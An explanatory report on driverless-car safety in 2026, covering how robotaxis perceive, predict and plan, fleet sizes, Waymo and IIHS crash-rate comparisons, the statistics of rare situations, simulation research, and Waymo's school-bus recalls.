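# Failure modes of near-perfect autonomous driving: rare situations, fallback behaviour and pedestrians

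## How does a driverless car drive, and what is it meant to do when it cannot?

In a driverless car, an automated driving system made up of sensors, computers and software does all the steering, braking and accelerating, and no human on board is responsible for the driving. In late 2026, companies in the United States, China and a few other countries run such cars as taxis, often called robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest known fleet, reports 82% fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Many of the remaining failures happen in unusual situations, and they are hard to understand without some idea of how the car handles ordinary ones.

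### One left turn

In a country that drives on the right, a car turning left at a city junction with a green light but no green arrow is making what engineers call an unprotected left turn. Oncoming traffic also has a green light, so the car has to find a gap in it, and people may be crossing the side street that the car is about to enter.

A driverless car first has to work out what is around it. Most carry cameras, radar and lidar, though Tesla, the main exception, relies on cameras. Lidar is a laser scanner that sends out pulses of light and times the echoes. An echo after 500 billionths of a second means an object is 75 metres away, because light travels the 150 metres there and back in that time. Radar measures speed well and works in fog. Cameras detect colour, which the car needs to tell a red light from a green one. Neural networks, which are software trained on examples rather than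 programmed with written instructions, turn the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a position, size, direction and speed. The list might include a van 70 metres away approaching at 50 km/h, a cyclist behind it and a woman standing on the far corner.

The car also has to locate itself, ideally to within about ten centimetres. Satellite positioning such as GPS is not accurate enough by itself, since it can be off by several metres between tall buildings and a lane is only three or four metres wide. Many systems therefore compare the kerbs, poles and building fronts they detect with a detailed map that the company made beforehand. Between matches, they track the car's movement by counting wheel turns and measuring acceleration. The map also records details that are hard to make out from the stop line, such as which signal governs which lane.

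The car must next predict what other road users will do, which is what makes the left turn difficult. At 50 km/h the van will reach the junction in 5.0 seconds. If the car must cover 15 metres to clear the van's lane, and accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 3.9 seconds, which leaves a margin of just over one second. If the van is doing 60 km/h instead, it arrives after 4.2 seconds and the margin shrinks to 0.3 seconds. Because a single prediction per road user is too unreliable when margins are this small, the software computes several possible futures for each and assigns each future a probability. For example, the van may hold its speed or accelerate to catch the light, and the woman may wait or step out.

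The planner, the part of the software that picks a path, scores candidate manoeuvres for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. Here the candidates include turning now and waiting for the van to pass. If the pedestrian steps out after the turn has begun, the car will have to stop for her across the oncoming lanes, so the planner should check that the exit is clear before starting the turn. Once the van has passed, and if the pedestrian is still on her corner, a controller converts the chosen path into steering, motor and brake commands. The cycle repeats several times a second, so the car can still abandon the turn in the first metre or two.

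Fifteen years ago engineers wrote much of the driving software by hand. Learned models now do most of the perception and prediction, and they are moving into planning. Tesla has gone a long way in that direction. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, it uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving. Roughly, the network learns the whole path from camera image to driving command. The Chinese operator Pony AI first trains its model in basic driving skills, then has it practise in simulation and adjusts it according to how each attempt turns out. This second stage is called reinforcement learning, and the company claims in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) that nothing else can get past the limits of human driving data. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, has built its own simulator,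 which the company says can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to The Straits Times.

The fixed rules that remain mostly set limits on the learned parts of the system. They typically cover where the car may go, how fast it may drive, when it must stop, and a last check that the chosen path hits nothing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a junction whose traffic light has lost power as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in turn. This looks like a rule of this sort. Companies publish little about exactly where the boundary between rules and learning lies, but it matters because the two fail differently. An engineer can read a rule and notice the case it leaves out, but nobody can read a large neural network that way, so its gaps tend to be found in testing or on the road.

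### Who has to act at the limit

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (the human does the driving) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a person could). The difference that matters here is who must act when the system reaches its limit. At level 2, or supervised automation, the system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being prompted. At level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the system requests it. At level 4 the system must bring the car to safety by itself, without a human taking over, as long as it is within its permitted conditions. Today's driverless cars are level 4. A car's make does not determine its level. In California regulators have required Tesla to keep a safety driver, who is answerable for the driving, behind the wheel of every robotaxi,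 while in Texas the company has run cars without any human supervisor on board since January 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

### Where the limits lie, and what should happen there

A Level 4 car should drive itself only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the developer designed the system. A car whose domain excludes snow should not set out in a snowstorm. The domain can also shrink. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in which they had entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The cars kept working on city streets,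 but freeways were in effect outside their domain.

Inside the domain there are still edge cases, meaning rare situations that the designers did not plan for or that the system handles badly. Waymo filed two safety recalls in the same week with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, and for a driverless car it usually means new software and no visit to a garage. One recall concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. What counts as an edge case depends on the system, and it can be something people find ordinary, such as a closed lane or a police officer. Many edge cases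 are harmless. Understanding Robots describes its writer's ride in a car from Zoox, an Amazon company, that drove up to a portable road sign blocking its lane, reversed about 100 feet and then changed lanes. An experienced driver would presumably have moved over sooner.

When the software is not confident enough about a situation, the car can send a request to remote assistance staff, who reply but normally do not steer the car. For example, a Waymo car at an unlit traffic light will sometimes request confirmation before it proceeds, and someone in an office checks the situation and replies.

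Sometimes no reply will help, for instance because the car is damaged. It should then try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which it can end the trip. The safest place to stop depends heavily on the situation. Suppose the car in the left turn loses its main lidar halfway across the junction. Stopping there would leave it in the path of oncoming traffic. The kerb of the side street, thirty metres further on, is a much better place to stop if the remaining sensors can get the car there.

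The wider principle is graceful degradation, which means that when something fails, the system should lose performance in controlled steps and not all at once. Waymo's account of the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 describes several such steps. Its cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and in some cases requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that some replies were late, which Waymo concedes added to congestion in some places. When the outage continued and officials urged residents to stay off the streets, the company paused the service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

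### Who operates driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. The news site Semafor reported, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). As of September, it served 15 major cities in eight US states and gave more than half a million paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles*). About two thirds of its cars are in three cities, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to a Bloomberg breakdown (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (cited in Hubbard,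 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

It is harder to tell how many Tesla cars carry passengers without a supervisor on a given day. On 25 November Tesla had 1,556 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. More than half were Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. A week earlier Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). These figures would make Tesla the larger operator in Texas, but Teslarati points out that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Bloomberg's figures for Waymo's four Texan cities at the start of September add up to only about 500 cars, and growth over the next eleven weeks probably does not explain the whole gap. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis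 Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a crowd-sourced tracker that puts Tesla's fleet in all states at just over 1,300, fewer than it has registered in Texas alone. Kothari adds that Tesla did not make clear whether its ten million miles include supervised ones.

Zoox is far smaller, with about 100 vehicles nationwide, according to Understanding Robots, which cites TechCrunch. The vehicles are symmetrical and have no steering wheel. Zoox serves the public in Las Vegas and parts of San Francisco, and in November it began carrying employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Its growth now depends less on permission, because a federal exemption of July 2026 lets it charge for rides, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge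 for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

In China, Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, which puts it well ahead of Tesla on paper. Its newest models run fully driverless commercial services, but the fleet total may include cars that still carry a safety driver. Baidu has not disclosed the size of its Apollo Go fleet, even in Shenzhen, one of its largest markets, so distance is a better guide to the size of that service. Baidu (2026) reports about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) for the third quarter, compared with the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo adds in a quarter. Apollo Go's 30 cities include Dubai, where it runs a fully driverless commercial service, and London, where it is still testing. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) cautions against treating the 30 cities as equal, since some are still running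 road tests and others have fully driverless service.

### Three kinds of failure

In fleets of this size, it helps to distinguish three kinds of failure, because a fix for one may not help with another. In the first kind, a single car meets something strange, as with the obstructed police officer. The damage is limited to one junction, and the fix is better software or a better fallback for the individual car.

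Sometimes many cars fail together. In late March 2026 a large number of Apollo Go cars stopped abnormally in Wuhan, and the service then took no paid orders anywhere in the city for a time. Huxiu reports that some districts have since reopened, but that in November the company was still running road tests in one of them to prepare for a return in stages. When one event makes many units fail, so that the failures are not independent, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures deserve a category of their own because average breakdown rates do not reveal them. If each of 1,000 cars breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the rest, one car breaks down per day on average, and a day with ten or more breakdowns comes about once in nine million days. If instead the cars never break down singly, but a faulty software update stops all 1,000 of them on one day in a thousand,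 the average is still one breakdown per day, but only this second fleet is ever likely to block a city.

Problems can also arise when the cars work as their designers intended, because people change their behaviour in response. A driver who has supervised a system through months of uneventful commuting may stop watching the road. A pedestrian who has learned that driverless cars always give way may stop waiting for a gap. In the left-turn example, the woman on the far corner could step off the kerb when the car is already halfway round, because she has noticed that these cars stop for her. The car would brake, as it should, and stop across the lane in the path of the next oncoming van.

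## How safe are driverless cars now, and why do rare situations stay hard?

On city streets, Waymo's cars get into far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver, and the evidence for this is now fairly strong. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Other operators are hard to assess because they publish few or no figures for the miles they drive. Rare situations are a separate problem, because a fleet can crash very seldom and still not have encountered most of the unusual situations it will eventually face.

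### The crash record

The 82% figure comes from a comparison that Waymo publishes on its website. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. US operators must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo counts its own from those reports. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes that police recorded in the same counties by the miles people drove there. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

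On this basis, an average driver would have been in about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with about 183 for Waymo's cars. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the numbers are 58 and 3. The gap is especially wide at junctions, where an average driver would have had 404 injury crashes and Waymo had 15. For injury crashes with pedestrians, the numbers are 93 and 7. The gap is narrowest for rear-end crashes, with 169 for the average driver and 88 for Waymo.

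Waymo's researchers published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the reductions then were 92% for injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% for injury crashes at junctions. Both are almost the same today (93% and 96%), although the mileage has nearly quintupled and the company has been expanding, so the early results were probably not due to chance.

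The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The study started with 1,692 federal crash reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, which covered only 977 separate incidents because many were duplicates. The researchers then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a human was driving, and very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. They read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

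According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Smart Cities Dive quotes the same two rates.

Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals next to its rates to show how much chance could affect them, and readers can calculate rough intervals from the counts. A count of 3 serious crashes is consistent with a true average of between 0.6 and 8.8 over this distance. Against an expected 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. In the table below, the first three rows use Waymo's figures to June 2026 and the last row uses IIHS's figures for 2021 to 2024. The intervals cover only chance variation in the number of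 driverless-car crashes, not mistakes in choosing the human benchmark or in judging which crashes to include.

| Type of crash | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
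| Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers have, while IIHS finds only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. They count different crashes, which explains part of the difference, but the benchmark probably matters too. Waymo weights the human rate towards the dense districts where its cars spend their time. This gives a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use an average for the whole urban area, including quieter districts. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but it makes a good part of the San Francisco result depend on a statistical adjustment. IIHS also finds that Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers in Austin, though this is based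 on few crashes.

### What the critics dispute

The complaint that these are a company's own figures is weaker than it used to be, because the crash reports go to a regulator that can investigate them, Waymo publishes the identifier of every case it counts, and IIHS reached a similar conclusion by another method. (Waymo's page does quote the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".) But both analyses take the mileage from Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to report miles, and most of Waymo's competitors do not report them voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Its president, David Harkey, said that the current data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.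 Reading every report by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow.

Using the average driver as the benchmark is more contentious. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with good automatic emergency braking might look impressive beside it regardless of how good its driving software is. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Emergency braking alone probably doesn't explain it either. Waymo estimates that such braking reduces rear-end crashes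 by about half, and those are only about a quarter of all crashes.

Waymo's cars can't be compared in the same way with only sober, attentive drivers. Police record how many crashes involve alcohol, but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The same gap rules out a comparison with professional taxi drivers. The 82% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of replacing average driving with a Waymo, but we can't infer from it that the car is safer than a careful driver.

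A smaller objection is that Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, and according to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag fires are also down by 82%. That is a good reply, though injury rates for occupied cars alone would be even better evidence.

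Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations because they play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Injury rates do leave out some of these problems, such as a car blocking a fire engine without touching it. Raw crash counts are not much help either. Infobae gives 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but in about 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People rarely report bumps that small, so there is no comparable figure for human drivers.

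The conditions also limit what the results show. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the data get hardly any snow, and the benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day. Waymo also combines miles driven under many versions of its software. This makes the average more precise, but a fault introduced in last week's update would barely change it, because the total is 271 million miles.

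### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

Suppose a fleet is involved in an average of r deaths per mile, and the deaths are independent. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. If the fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is the value of r that would give such a record a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n deaths per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

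Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. For 3/n to fall to that rate, n must reach 250 million miles, all without a death. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, made this argument well known. It used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover.

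Waymo has since driven the distance that seemed, at the time, to show that test driving could never settle the matter. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison covered 220.6 million miles through the end of March 2026. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet must have passed 250 million around the end of May and should have reached 320 million by the end of September.

These miles included at least one death. In September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. It would be hard to blame the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's mistake, so a fair comparison has to count his death. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and showing parity with human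 drivers takes 395 million miles. With two deaths, it takes 525 million. If the motorcyclist's death is the only one so far and no others follow, Waymo would reach the required 395 million miles early in 2027.

Even then, the test is crude. The figure of 1.2 covers every kind of road in the country, including rural highways, and Waymo advises against using national averages for its cities. The national rate also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo divides them by Waymo's miles alone, which makes Waymo look worse than it should. For example, if two cars drive 100 miles each and then collide, the first method gives one crash per 200 miles and the second gives one per 100. Finally, even if Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human one, it would still have a 45% chance of failing the test through at least one death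 in 250 million miles.

For these reasons the figure for serious injuries and deaths combined (3 crashes where an average driver would have had 58) is better evidence for now. It would be misleading only if driverless cars had few serious crashes but an unusually large share of those were fatal. Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, and fatal human crashes mostly involve speed, drink and inattention. Situations that might defeat a driverless car would be missing unless they had also defeated human drivers.

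### A thousand rare things or a hundred thousand

Koopman's best-known argument, made in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), is that the usual way of improving a driverless car, repeatedly driving it until something goes wrong and fixing the problem, may stop yielding much improvement long before the car is safe enough. Whether this happens depends on how rare situations are distributed, and engineers can learn almost nothing about that from average performance.

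In a hypothetical town called Thinville, there are 1,000 types of rare situation, and a car meets each one once per 10 million miles on average, while in Heavyville there are 100,000 types, each met once per billion miles. In both towns, a car meets some rare situation about once every 10,000 miles, so a company testing in one of them could not tell from this rate which town it was in.

After 100 million miles, the cars in Thinville have met each type ten times on average. The chance that a given type has never turned up is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, so the company has very probably seen all 1,000 types. In Heavyville, the cars have met each type only 0.1 times on average. That chance is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%, which leaves roughly 90,000 types that the cars have not yet met.

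| | Thinville | Heavyville |
|---|---|---|
| Types of rare situation | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| How often a car meets each type | once per 10 million miles | once per billion miles |
| Rare situations of any type | one per 10,000 miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| Types still unseen after 100 million miles | about 0.005% | about 90% |
| Miles between new surprises from then on | about 220 million | about 11,000 |

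In the last row, after 100 million miles and about 10,000 repairs, the company in Heavyville has increased the distance between new surprises only from 10,000 miles to 11,000. By the rule of three, it would have to drive 3 billion miles to see 95% of the types, which would take fifteen years at Waymo's present pace.

All of this assumes, optimistically, that once a car has met a type of situation, engineers fix how the car handles it for good. They may not notice an encounter that ended without a crash, a learned model may need many examples before it improves, and a repair can break something else. New types of situation also keep appearing. However, a car will get through many situations it has never met, and most of its failures do no harm beyond holding up traffic. Real situations also vary widely in frequency, so reality is presumably some mixture of the two towns.

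An operator could estimate which town it is in using a method I. J. Good published in 1953, based on wartime work with Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The chance that the next rare event is of a new type is about equal to the share of events so far whose type has come up exactly once. Of the first 10,000 events, almost none would be of a type seen only once in Thinville, compared with about 9,000 in Heavyville. Sorting events into types is hard, because somebody has to decide whether a fallen tree and a fallen lamp post are the same type. Waymo's published crash data has only eleven broad crash types, which is much too coarse for this estimate.

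Waymo responds that its cars have hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience and regularly encounter hard cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It argues that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled these cases badly. This is convincing for situations that come up regularly, but Koopman's argument is about those that don't, and an observer would expect a good fleet to have a low crash rate in either town.

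### Seeing more without driving more

One remedy is to practise in simulation. A company that has met a situation once can rebuild it on a computer and replay it thousands of times with different speeds, weather and bystanders. This makes the assumption that companies can fix a problem after one encounter much more realistic. Simulation helps less with the 90,000 types that nobody has met, because somebody first has to think of them. Even a simulator as large as Baidu's can miss a type that never appeared in the data and that no engineer thought of.

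Video from other people's cameras may help more. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a type of situation that comes up once per billion miles happens about 3,200 times a year. If cameras captured usable video of one in a thousand of those occurrences, a researcher with access to all of it would have examples of about 96% of Heavyville's types within a year.

Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) show in *Dash2Sim* that ordinary dashcam video can be turned into simulated driving tests, at least for roadworks. They started with 4,375 recordings from US cities. A single moving camera cannot establish how large or how far away things are, so they matched each recording to nearby Google Street View images with known positions. They used these to rebuild 4,244 scenes in three dimensions, including the cones, barrels and barriers. To filter out bad reconstructions, they sent a simulated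 car along the path the human driver had taken. None of the drivers had caused an incident, so a low score suggested a fault in the reconstruction. About half of the scenes, 2,201, scored above 90 out of 100 and went into the test set.

### Can a model handle what it has never met?

People can respond sensibly to a hazard they have never seen before. A driver who meets a loose horse on a ring road for the first time will slow down and give it room, because she knows roughly how horses behave. The main reply to Koopman is that newer driving models can increasingly do the same, either by generalising from similar cases or by reasoning about the scene.

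The reply is strong. Suppose that Heavyville's 100,000 types fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that a model which has learned to handle one member of a family can handle the other 99. A car meets each family once per 10 million miles, so Heavyville becomes equivalent to Thinville, and 100 million miles of testing is plenty. If learning to handle one member doesn't help with the others, the original figures still apply. The disagreement is therefore about how much learning carries over, which researchers can measure by testing models on situations that were largely missing from their training.

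Ghosh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their roadworks scenes, using five planners, each trained or tuned on a million examples of mostly normal driving. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the simulated car moved as the planner directed, so each decision affected the situations that followed. The planners also received the true position of everything around them, so perception errors could not explain any failures.

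The three purely learned planners scored 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7 out of 100, while a planner that follows hand-written rules scored 53.0. Adding a rule-based safety check to the best learned planner produced a hybrid that scored 57.5, the highest result. One learned planner collided in 52% of scenes. Another collided in only 4%, mainly because it made so little progress. The human drivers' paths all scored above 90 because the test included only scenes where they did.

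Roadworks often send traffic into a lane that drivers would not normally use, but the planners tended to stay in the usual one. When the researchers ran a follow-up test that did not penalise this and counted every mapped lane as open, the hybrid's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, and its rate of leaving the permitted area fell from 17.8% to 1.2%. The planners had learned, or been programmed, to follow the centre of the lane, but had not learned the more general rule that a line of cones overrides the painted markings. Ghosh and colleagues sensibly conclude that learned planners would benefit from training data with more unusual roadworks, which implies that these models did need examples of such cases.

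Planners built on vision-language models might be expected to do better, because these models are trained on huge amounts of text and images, which should include horses and traffic cones in many settings other than driving. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared one such planner, Poutine, with RAP, a more conventional end-to-end planner, on 151 difficult scenes from a long-tail dataset released by Waymo. The researchers used a version of Poutine they had rebuilt because the original was not available. For each scene, human reviewers compared the planner's proposed path with the path an expert driver took, and judged whether the planner's path added any danger. The reviewers used a list of 32 kinds of threat, which the researchers drew from California's driver handbook, and software agents helped to check and classify the answers.

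Poutine's path added a threat in 65% of scenes and RAP's in 51%. These rates are less alarming than they seem, because the researchers asked reviewers to flag anything that could plausibly turn out badly, and the largest category was poor driving quality. Threats of collision appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's. Those rates are still high for a car with no driver, even in scenes chosen for their difficulty, and Poutine did worse despite having broader background knowledge.

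The same experiment also tested whether general-purpose models recognise danger. Two small models, ChatGPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.5-9B, were given the expert's path and the planner's, and did little better than chance at deciding whether the planner's was more dangerous. ChatGPT-5.4-Mini raised no false alarms but caught only 8% of the threats. After training on examples, an even smaller Qwen model was right 83% of the time, though on a very small test set. Larger models might well do better without special training.

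*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles and the driverless-car company Motional, adds support for reasoning. Huang and colleagues searched Motional's driving logs for moments when something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored 5 or more. This produced 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, most with written notes on where things are, why the car acted as it did, and what would probably have happened if it had acted differently. Huang and colleagues report that models trained with these notes plan better, even when they produce no written reasoning while driving. If so, the notes improve what the model learns from each clip, which would help in Heavyville, where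 clips of any one type are scarce.

A better score does not show that a model can cope with a type of situation that was missing from its training, because the test clips come from the same company's logs as the training clips and were selected by the same procedure. Gemini wrote the first drafts of the notes, and the human experts agreed with only 76% of its judgements about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. This gives some idea of how well a strong general model reasons about driving unaided.

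Scores like these are not forecasts of crash rates. The planners are research models, not the much larger systems that Waymo or Baidu put on the road, which have further layers of checks. A planned path that looks dangerous for five seconds may never lead to a crash, because the car replans several times a second. High scores can also mislead. Sun and colleagues point out that strong planners now score near or above human level on the common simulation benchmarks, where the other simulated cars may give way too readily. On Waymo's long-tail dataset, 40% of the planned paths in the top tenth by human raters' scores still added a threat. Poutine stayed closest to the expert's path on average but was the most dangerous planner tested, because deviating by half a metre in a dangerous direction can matter more than deviating by three metres in a harmless one.

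The benchmarks are more useful for locating a weakness than for measuring overall safety. Sun and colleagues found a 73% overlap between the scenes in which the planners added a threat, although the planners work in quite different ways. This suggests that some situations are hard for driving models in general, and that switching to another design will not solve the problem. Roadworks seem to be one of these situations. Ghosh and colleagues chose them for their test because commercial driverless cars were still getting into trouble there in 2026, despite having far more data and computing power behind them than any of the planners in the simulator.

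## Which unusual situations have defeated driverless cars, and did the repairs hold?

Since December 2025, Waymo has issued recalls over how its driverless cars respond to stopped school buses, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. The cars continued to pass stopped school buses and enter closed lanes after Waymo updated its fleet to prevent this. The fix for hand signals is too recent to judge.

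The best evidence comes from the recall reports that manufacturers write for NHTSA, which publishes them. Each report describes the defect, how it was discovered and what the remedy does. The explanations of what went wrong are therefore mostly Waymo's own.

### School buses

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm that swings out while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road. The bus works as a traffic signal for perhaps a minute, and a driverless car has to recognise when that minute starts and ends.

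Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a conflict between an older feature and a newer one. The older feature moves a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classed a waiting Waymo as an obstacle to the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way, giving that priority over the bus's stop arm.

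The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of no collisions and 12 citations for this behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The formal recall followed in December, after the repair was in place.

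The Austin school district reported five more violations to NHTSA in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took twelve days. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district described a car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was solved. It documented 19 violations in all, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

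A case from 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the repair, had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus stopped on the other side of an undivided street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

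The November correction, as Waymo describes it, could not have prevented this, because the car did not move off to get out of the bus's way. It stopped and asked a sensible question, and a human agent gave the wrong answer. Investigators have not yet explained why. One possible safeguard is to keep the car stopped for as long as its sensors detect red lights, whatever the agent replies, but a car that was confident about the lights would not have needed to ask. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Three overtook it in the adjacent lane, a fourth passed it while the Waymo was waiting, and a fifth followed the Waymo through.

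Waymo's recall therefore covered only one way of illegally passing a school bus. NHTSA had asked more broadly about any passing of a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing, and any passing while the stop arm is out.

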